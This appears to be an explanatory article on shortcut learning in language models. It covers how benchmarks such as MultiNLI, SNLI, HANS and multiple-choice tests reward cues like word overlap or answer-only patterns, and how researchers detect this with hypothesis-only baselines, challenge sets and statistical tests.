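# Shortcut learning in language models and the gap between standard and adversarial benchmark scores

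## What a shortcut is and how one is detected

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system learns a rule that gives right answers on the usual test data but differs from the task the test's makers wanted to measure. This matters for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare language models, because a benchmark score counts right answers and does not record how the model arrived at them.

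If "The judge was paid by the actor" is true, then "The actor paid the judge" is also true. A reader sees this by working out who paid whom. A program could reach the same answer more crudely, by answering "it follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. But "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words as "The judge was paid by the actor", so the program would wrongly answer that "The actor paid the judge" follows from it too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) use these two pairs in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to introduce HANS, a test set they built to detect reliance on this rule and two related ones.

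On a test that has only pairs of the first kind, the reader and the word counter both score 100%, however many pairs it contains. On a test split evenly between the two kinds, the reader still scores 100% but the word counter scores 50%, the same as chance. If one pair in ten has the payment reversed, the word counter scores 90%, and so does a system that analyses the sentences but makes mistakes on a tenth of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) conclude in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* that a benchmark cannot distinguish a solution based on cues from one based on inference when both score alike. A high score on such a benchmark therefore does not show whether a system understands the sentences.

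### The definition

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions, such as real-world use. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all decision rules, meaning all mappings from inputs to answers. Most rules do not fit the training data. Of those that do, some fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. The rest include both the shortcuts and the intended solution, and only the intended solution keeps working when the data change in a systematic way.

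Test data are "the same kind" as the training data, or in distribution, when they come from the same source by the same sampling process. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this as $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the right answer. When the two distributions differ, the test data are out of distribution. In the example, $X$ is a pair of sentences and $Y$ is "follows" or "does not follow". If almost every training pair with full word overlap has the answer "follows", the same will be true of a fresh sample from the same source, and the word counter will do well on it. A test set in which half the overlapping pairs reverse the payment may use the same vocabulary and simple grammar, but it is out of distribution because overlap no longer predicts the answer.

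Which rule counts as the intended one depends on what people expect a model to learn. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons in which the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape sorts them correctly, but so does a rule based on position or one that counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller. For most tasks of interest, nobody can write down the intended rule, which is why people use machine learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers start from generalisation and look for features that give high accuracy in distribution, while others start from robustness and look for features that are brittle under attack. The paper proposes combining the two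 approaches and defining reliance on a shortcut by comparing features. This definition suits the likely case of a model that uses word overlap for some sentences and grammar for others.

Word overlap is one of several shortcuts in language data. Du and colleagues also describe lexical shortcuts (answering "contradiction" whenever "no" or "never" appears), position shortcuts (looking for the answer in the sentence position where it usually appears) and shortcuts based on a text's style. Their survey focuses on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

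### Natural language inference and its test sets

The example of the judge and the actor comes from a task called natural language inference (NLI). The model gets a premise and a hypothesis and must classify how the truth of the premise bears on the hypothesis. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected the most widely used set of such pairs, MultiNLI (often MNLI), and describe it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed paid workers a premise and asked for three new sentences: one that is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true (entailment), one that is necessarily false or inappropriate (contradiction), and one that is neither (neutral). "I am a lacto-vegetarian", followed by "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", is a neutral pair. For the test and development sets, four more workers labelled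 each pair, and the majority label became the official answer.

These labels are based on what an ordinary reader would infer, which is a looser standard than logical proof. In the reversed payment example, the judge paid the actor, but the actor may also have paid the judge on some other occasion, so the strict label is neutral. Most readers, though, would take the premise to suggest otherwise and might choose contradiction. McCoy and colleagues avoided the dispute by merging neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", which also raises the expected accuracy of random guessing from one in three to one in two.

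One reason Williams and colleagues give for using natural language inference (NLI) as a benchmark is that success requires a thorough grasp of sentence meaning and no other difficult machinery. This also makes NLI suitable for studying shortcuts. Another advantage is that its inputs have two separable parts, so a researcher can hide the premise and test whether the hypothesis alone is enough to find the answer.

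A standard set is a test set from the same source as the usual training or benchmark data. MultiNLI's "matched" test examples are standard because they come from the same five genres of English as the training pairs. Its "mismatched" examples come from five other genres, so they are out of distribution in topic and style. But workers wrote the hypotheses in both sets under much the same instructions, so any habit of theirs that reveals the answer could appear in both. A change of distribution reveals a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the answer and the feature the shortcut uses.

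A challenge set is built so that the suspected shortcut gives wrong answers or no help. (In the title of the MultiNLI paper, "challenge corpus" means only a demanding one.) The idea predates neural language models. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces it to the test suites of the 1990s, many of them for machine translation. Most benchmarks take their text from existing collections, so they reflect how often each phenomenon occurs and measure average performance well but rare phenomena poorly. A test suite doesn't preserve these natural frequencies, but it gives its makers more control over the examples. They write the examples by hand or fill templates with words from a list. Templates give them more control but make the examples somewhat less natural.

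A sentence pair on which word overlap gives the right answer is a supporting example for that shortcut, and a pair on which it gives the wrong answer is a conflicting example. A good challenge set usually needs both, because a program that answered "does not follow" to every pair would score 100% on the conflicting examples alone.

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the standard set minus its accuracy on the challenge set, in percentage points. If a word counter scores 90% on a standard set where one pair in ten is conflicting, and 50% on a challenge set where half the pairs are, its gap is 40 points.

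Shortcuts can also be detected without challenge sets. Hiding the premise gives a partial-input baseline, which shows that a dataset permits a shortcut but not whether a given model uses it. Another method removes part of the input and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis delete whole classes of words. Without its nouns, the first pair becomes "The was paid by the" and "The paid the", and a model that still answers such items correctly must be using something other than who paid whom. Du and colleagues also describe feature attribution, which scores each input word by its contribution to the model's answer. A high score for "not" and low scores for the rest of the sentence would point to a lexical shortcut.

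### Fine-tuned and prompted, open-weight and closed

The definition assumes that a model's training data is known, which is not always the case. A fine-tuned model is trained first on general text and then on examples of a single task, often several hundred thousand NLI pairs. For such a model, "in distribution" means more pairs from the same collection. A prompted model gets no training for the particular test. The user states the task in words, with no solved examples (zero-shot prompting), with a few (few-shot), or with a request to reason in steps before answering (chain-of-thought). Since the model's training text covers much of the web, nobody can say exactly what is in distribution for it. As a substitute, researchers treat the familiar benchmark as the standard set and anything that systematically departs from it as the challenge set.

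Researchers can also inspect some models more fully than others. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it, and read the probability it gives to each possible answer. A closed model can be used only through its maker's service, which returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely words, and the maker may replace the model without changing its name. Open-weight models don't always have public training data. Of the four that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran themselves, only the two from the OLMo family have public pre-training data. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, point out that test questions can more easily enter the training of open-weight models unnoticed, because many parties fine-tune, merge and redistribute them.

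### Four things that resemble a shortcut

Shortcut learning should produce a gap between standard and adversarial benchmark scores, but at least four other things can too, and researchers often confuse them with shortcut learning. In practice, the two scores alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions, and lists the routes by which they get in: benchmark files scraped from the web, blog posts and worked solutions, benchmark-like material in the data for later training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a better leaderboard score. Chai and colleagues define three levels. Training data may hold exact copies of test items, rewordings with the same meaning, or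 other items from the same distribution, such as a second random slice of the same benchmark. In their notation the usual effect is

$$\text{Perf}(f_{\text{con}}, D_{\text{test}}) > \text{Perf}(f_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{test}}),$$

where $f_{\text{con}}$ is the contaminated model, $f_{\text{clean}}$ an uncontaminated one and $D_{\text{test}}$ the benchmark. The gap then opens from the top. Leaked answers lift the standard score, a newly written challenge set gets no such lift, and the model may be no worse on the new questions than its real ability warrants.

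Chai and colleagues call recall of leaked items a shortcut, but recall behaves differently from a shortcut such as word overlap. Memory helps with items a model has seen and their close variants, whereas word overlap works on any new pair of the right kind. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis turn this difference into two predictions about damaged questions. If a model relies on memory, the damage should reduce its accuracy less on items that were in its training data than on items that were not. If it relies on a shortcut, its accuracy should hold up on items that contain the cue, seen or unseen, until someone removes the cue itself. The third level of contamination blurs the distinction because it includes the ordinary practice of fine-tuning on MultiNLI's training pairs and testing on its matched set. That fine-tuning also gives a model the chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote the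 pairs.

A system that uses no shortcut can still fail an example because the sentence is hard to parse. The premise "The actor the judge the senator knew hired paid the lawyer" entails "The actor paid the lawyer" but not "The judge paid the lawyer", and both hypotheses overlap with it completely. A system with no overlap rule may misread this premise, as may a human reader. If a challenge set has more such sentences than the standard set, scores will drop for everyone. Difficulty should cause errors on both supporting and conflicting examples, while an overlap rule causes them only on the conflicting ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests with a clear change of distribution, a well-defined intended solution, and questions on which most current models struggle, but the last criterion can select for difficulty as well as for shortcuts. Belinkov and Glass add that whether anyone should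 expect a system to handle specially chosen hard cases depends on what they want it for, and they suggest comparing its performance with that of humans on the same items.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists the choice and order of solved examples and the names of the answer labels among its causes. If a model relies on a shortcut, we can predict the direction of its errors. For example, high word overlap pushes the answer towards "follows". From prompt sensitivity, we can predict only that answers will change. It can still produce a gap between standard and challenge scores if the model is asked for "entailment, neutral or contradiction" on the standard set and "Does it follow, yes or no?" on the challenge set, or if someone has rephrased every challenge question.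 Part of such a gap may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in one fixed form.

Then there are attacks optimised against one model. Belinkov and Glass give the basic recipe. Starting from an input $x$ that the model $f$ labels $l$, the attacker searches for the nearest input $x'$ that gets a different label:

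$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = l,\; f(x') = l',\; l \neq l'.$$

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters to search for an altered input that makes the model fail, while a black-box attack searches without them. The distance between the original and altered inputs is easy to measure for images but not for text, where "compensated" is no fixed distance from "paid" and a careless substitution can change the correct answer as well as the model's. Geirhos and colleagues describe such attacks as tests on the worst out-of-distribution data for one particular model. They take a successful attack that preserves meaning as a sign that the model may be using something like a shortcut. But an attacker starts by finding a failure and need not know its cause, whereas the maker of a challenge set starts with a rule that the model is suspected of using.

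The word "adversarial" also covers two ways of building whole test sets against a model, which *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines. In adversarial filtering, many simple classifiers trained on one model's internal representations answer each question, and the procedure repeatedly discards the questions that most of them get right. In the other method, people write questions while a model answers live, and they get a reward when it fails. Either method may fit the set so closely to one model's failures that it no longer measures the ability in question. The set may also collect items whose official labels people dispute. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a standard set correctly and their errors are unrelated. A test made only of the questions the first model missed gives that model 0% and the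 second about 80%. The first model then has a gap of 80 points and the second almost none, although they are equally good.

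## Dataset statistics: answers that can be guessed without doing the task

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a program given only the hypotheses can label more than half of them correctly in two of the best-known natural language inference (NLI) datasets. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label. For example, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" could be true, false or undecided, depending on what the premise says about the woman.

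They worked with MultiNLI and its predecessor SNLI, a Stanford corpus built on photo captions. They removed the premises from the training and test pairs, then trained fastText to predict each label from the hypothesis alone. FastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Its accuracy on SNLI was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI's matched set it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4%. It did almost as well on the mismatched set (52.3%), so most of what it had learned did not depend on genre.

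### Where the cues come from

One premise in SNLI is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". To write the entailed hypothesis, the crowd worker replaced the woman and two men with "at least three people". The worker added a purpose ("to help provide for her family") for the neutral hypothesis and a "not" for the contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers relied on recipes to write hypotheses quickly. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction, as did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity a photo might show. Neutral hypotheses often add a reason, a purpose or a detail the premise doesn't support, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite". Entailed hypotheses often replace a specific noun with a generic one, so that a dog becomes an animal and a guitar an instrument. They are also shorter than neutral ones.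 In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral one has nine. The instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns. Their sample premise has two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers are that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

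To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. For example, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, give counts for about a quarter of SNLI. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times there, 84% of them (about 1,467) in contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, about a third (582) would be in contradictions. The ratio of 1,467 to 582 is 2.52, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.92.

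A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, which is higher than the PMI of "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI, which lowers the one-off word to about 0.01 and leaves "sleeping" at 0.83. Even the most informative words were fairly rare. "Nobody" alone can't account for a score of 67%, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues.

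### Easy and Hard items

Gururangan and colleagues also used the classifier to split the test set, calling the items it got right Easy and the rest Hard. They then tested three leading NLI models of the time, all of which took both sentences as input. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched set, it scored 87.6% on the Easy items and 64.1% on the Hard ones.

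Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The 21-point drop on SNLI is what one would expect if they did. But DIIN's score of 72.7% is more than twice chance, on items that the premise-blind classifier got wrong, so DIIN must have been using the premise too. Hard items may also be harder for other reasons. For instance, an item with a mistaken or disputed label is likely to be among them, since cues in the hypothesis seldom point to a wrong label.

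In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested later models on the same Hard items. RoBERTa, which was trained on a large body of general text before its NLI training, scored 82.7% on these items and 91.7% on all of SNLI. They also built a stricter split using phrases that predict one label at least 80% of the time in training. An item counts as hard only if every such phrase in it predicts a wrong label. In one hard item, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring. The hypothesis, "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", is labeled entailment, but "no" predicts contradiction and "his way" predicts neutral. On this split, RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy items and 75.8% on the hard ones.

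Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance the cues across the labels than discard the Easy items, for two reasons. First, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a cue for those labels. Second, an example that contains a cue can still be valid. A dog is an animal, for instance, and a model that never sees such pairs in training may not learn to make the inference.

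### Competency problems

PMI ranks words but does not say how strong a link between word and label has to be before it counts as a flaw. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With $K$ labels this means

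$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

for every label $y$ and every feature $x_i$. Their argument is that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. A model that profits from one word in isolation has therefore learned something about the people who produced the data, and not how language works.

They also show why human authors will rarely meet the standard. Suppose a writer thinks of equally many positive and negative sentences with the word "amazing", but discards a share $r$ of the negative ones because they do not come naturally. Out of 100 such sentences, the 50 positive ones survive and so do $50(1-r)$ of the negative ones. The positive share is then

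$$\frac{50}{50 + 50(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r},$$

which is two thirds when $r$ is one half. More data from the same writers will not bring this share back to a half. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

For detection they use a z-test. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat{p}$ of them with a given label, and the expected share is $p_0$, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

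For "sleeping" and contradiction, with $\hat{p} = 0.84$, $p_0 = 1/3$ and $n = 1747$, $z$ is about 45. Gardner and colleagues lowered the significance threshold because they tested some 28,000 words in SNLI, so a word needs a $z$ of roughly 5 to be significant. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has the highest possible PMI but a $z$ of only 2.4. A word that occurs 20,000 times, 36% of them in neutral hypotheses, has a PMI of only 0.08 but a $z$ of 8. In SNLI, the test flags common words such as "to" and "for", which have the highest $z$ values for neutral.

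Gardner and colleagues then checked whether a model picks up such links. They gave one-word inputs to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

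The obvious objection is that words in real language are informative. A film review that contains "amazing", for example, is probably favourable. Gardner and colleagues accept this, but write that the cue is useful for sorting reviews and is a problem only for someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. That answer works less well for some of their own data. Their second experiment tested whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, and they found that a phrase with "of" after "have" almost always belongs to the noun. They don't count this as a flaw, because English grammar hardly allows anything else. The z-test finds departures from an ideal, and a person still has to decide which of them come from the language and which from the dataset's writers. The number of words it flags also doesn't measure how bad a dataset is,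 because that number grows with the size of the dataset even when the writers' habits stay the same.

### NLI pairs from language models

The cues became stronger when Proebsting and Poliak replaced SNLI's workers, who may have been tired or hurried, with language models. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the workers' instructions and had them write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's premises. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses, based on the early pre-trained language model BERT, scored 72% on the matching part of SNLI, 86% on Mistral's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

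The models had their own stock phrases and used them more often than people used theirs. GPT-4 put "swimming in a pool" into more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the examples in the instructions. Others were the same words that people used, and a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, well above its 72% on SNLI itself. A follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), reports the same pattern. Even so, when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

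Training data still contains cues left by human writers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds that every hypothesis containing the words "nobody is" in its training data is labeled a contradiction.

A recent dataset on Southeast Asian culture is a weaker counterexample than its scores suggest. *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, gets an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 87% on its normal items with the premise and 24% without. Since random guessing would give 33%, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues. But the researchers prompted Gemma without training it on the hypotheses, so it had no chance to learn the writers' habits. A model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever there is no premise would get about 17% if F1 is averaged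 over three equally common labels. A fairer comparison with the 67% on SNLI would need a classifier trained on SEA-NLI's own hypotheses.

### Multiple-choice answers without the question

Most current benchmarks for general-purpose models are multiple-choice tests, for which the partial-input baseline gives a model the options without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open-weight models this way on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text). The models had a few solved examples in the prompt but no special training. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, they scored higher than they would have by always picking the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a model wrote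 the wrong ones.

Balepur and colleagues tested how models could choose the right answer without seeing the question. To test for memory, they showed the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the right answer four times under different letters. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and none did. They then had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were also comparing options with each other. The last test asked the models to guess the missing question and answer that. In 43 hand-checked cases where LLaMA-2 had guessed an answerable question and picked the right option, the guess meant the same as the original question 42% of the time.

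Fine-tuning a model on the options alone exposes much more of the leak than prompting does. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options and a chance score of 10%, fine-tuning raised its score from 23% to 41%. On the original MMLU, where chance is 25%, the fine-tuned model scored 39%. A language model wrote most of MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options make the leak worse. They also tested GoldenSwag, a selection from HellaSwag whose makers wanted to reduce such problems. Without the context, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended, but the fine-tuned model did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%.

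Researchers disagree about what these scores mean. Chandak and colleagues treat them as evidence that multiple choice tests measure the wrong skill, because a model only has to tell right options from wrong ones instead of producing an answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, object that a model may choose correctly without the question by using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. They gave 12 newer models only the options, and the best, GPT-5, scored 55.7% on ARC. They also read the written reasoning of three of the models. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or reconstructed the question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose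 the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed several standard checks.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) flags an item only if strong models answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this criterion cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Removing the flagged items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

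This means the models are not guessing in the crudest way, but they still rely on the answer options to reconstruct the question, and a person who asks an open question doesn't provide options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown compared 27 models across 15 benchmarks and found that large models that reason after seeing the options score well above what they score with free-text answers. The multiple-choice score therefore overstates how often a model would be right without options, whichever strategy it used.

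The newest evidence comes from the test for Ukrainian appeal judges. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 questions from the test and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, eight times per question, in random orders. He removed every question that Haiku answered correctly five or more times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected by chance. He then gave other models the options for these remaining items, again without the questions.

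Some models favour one letter whatever the options say, an example of response bias, and this alone can lift a score above 25% if the right answer often has that letter. Ovcharov therefore computed what each model's letter preferences would earn and subtracted it:

| Model | Accuracy without the question | Expected from letter preference | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
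| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama chose A on 92% of the items, so without the correction it would have looked like a successful guesser. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did extract the answer from the options, even though the items had been considered clean because a weaker model failed on them. Filtering against the weaker model therefore did not protect the test against better ones.

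The stronger models may be using knowledge of the law to pick answers from the options alone. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognise the first as its wording, even without the question. Ovcharov also checked whether the models had memorised the published exam. Gemini could reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those items than others without the question. The leak disappears on LEXam, another legal benchmark, because options such as "i and iii" only refer to statements in the question.

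### Available is not the same as used

These scores don't show what a model does when it has the full input. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this on twelve models with 820 questions from six commonsense datasets. The questions were easy to answer from the options alone and were selected to expose over-reliance on the options. When given both the question and the options, the models did not over-rely on the options. A model that can guess from the options may still use the question when it has one.

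A low score does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either, because a premise-blind classifier can find only cues within the hypothesis. Word overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a dataset could pass this test perfectly and still reward a model that only counts shared words.

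## Diagnostic test sets for models trained on one dataset

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to detect reliance on word overlap, which hypothesis-only tests miss. They identified the kinds of sentence pairs for which an overlap rule would give wrong answers, generated thousands of them, and tested four models trained on MultiNLI.

### Three nested rules

HANS targets three rules, each a narrower version of the one before. The lexical overlap rule accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise, so it wrongly accepts the reversed payment between the judge and the actor. The subsequence rule accepts a hypothesis only if its words appear side by side and in the same order in the premise. It rejects the reversed payment but wrongly accepts "The actor danced" given "The doctor near the actor danced". The constituent rule also requires the words to form a complete grammatical unit in the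 premise. It wrongly accepts "The artist slept" given "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Adopting these rules would cause a model few errors on the MultiNLI training set. McCoy and colleagues found that 2,158 of the 392,702 training pairs support the overlap rule and 261 conflict with it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The subsequence rule (1,274 against 72) and the constituent rule (1,004 against 58) are right about 95% of the time. In 133 of the 261 pairs that conflict with the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these pairs correctly by adding a rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000, as evidence against the overlap rule.

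Each rule has five templates that support it and five that conflict with it. One conflicting template has the premise "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and a hypothesis made up of the second noun and the verb. The test set contains 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. Items for a broader rule exclude cases that a narrower rule also covers.

Templates also let them control for implausible sentences and unfamiliar verb constructions, either of which could have confused the results. In a pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", a model could reject the second sentence simply because it is absurd, so they chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can hardly learn this from training data in which "believe" is never followed by a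 clause. They therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction the template uses.

The models chose among MultiNLI's three labels, and McCoy and colleagues then merged neutral and contradiction. Merging the two labels before training gave similar results.

### Near-perfect on one half, near zero on the other

Of the four models, DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree with each sentence. BERT, the strongest, was pretrained on a large body of general text before its training on MultiNLI. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

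| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, supporting pairs | Conflicting: overlap | Conflicting: subsequence | Conflicting: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT got nearly all the HANS pairs that support an overlap rule right and nearly all the pairs that conflict with it wrong, as a model following that rule would. Its average over all of HANS is about 55%, close to the score expected from guessing, but guessing would get about half of each kind right.

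BERT got few conflicting pairs right, and its accuracy varied with sentence structure. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Among the overlap items, it did best on sentences with "and", where it correctly labeled 39% of invalid inferences as invalid, such as the inference from "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" to "The presidents saw the tourists". However, it also labeled 23% of the valid inferences from such sentences as invalid, so part of the 39% may come from a general tendency to label inferences from sentences with "and" as invalid.

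BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, even though it scored 0% on swaps. Yoav Goldberg had shown that the same version of BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model probably had the grammatical information but that it had not learned from MultiNLI how the information bears on inference.

Another explanation is that HANS is hard. To test this, three linguists who did not know the project and 95 paid crowd workers labeled some of the items. The linguists scored 97% and the crowd workers 76%. In earlier work, workers from the same platform scored 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. Some of its sentences resemble ones that psychologists use because they confuse readers. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some readers believe that Jerry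 played the violin.

Crowd workers scored 75% on the HANS pairs where the answer is entailment and 77% on the pairs where it is not. Difficult sentences led them to make both kinds of error. BERT's errors fell almost entirely on the non-entailment pairs, where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, so difficulty alone cannot explain them. If the workers had also failed mainly on those pairs, the HANS results would not have distinguished use of the overlap rule from ordinary misreading.

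### Training on the missing examples

If the rules come from the training data, adding examples that conflict with them should help. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, and retrained all four models on MultiNLI plus these pairs. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and ESIM and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA still got only 26% of the overlap pairs that conflict with the rule right, because it ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". BERT's score on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but DA's fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

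To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers retrained them five more times, each time leaving out six of the thirty sentence types and testing on those. BERT improved on some of the omitted types. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on subject-object swaps, and from 8% to 84% on pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors".

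"The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and the original BERT got every pair of this type right. After retraining without these pairs, it got none right. The added data still contained passives whose hypothesis does not follow, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, answering "no" to passives in general. When the researchers instead left out the passives that do not entail their hypothesis and kept those that do, BERT again scored 0% on the missing type.

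The retrained BERT was also tested on comparative sentences from another research group, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a different order. Its accuracy on the conflicting items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A near-perfect HANS score after such training therefore shows that a model can handle HANS's templates, but is weaker evidence that it has stopped relying on overlap.

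### Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

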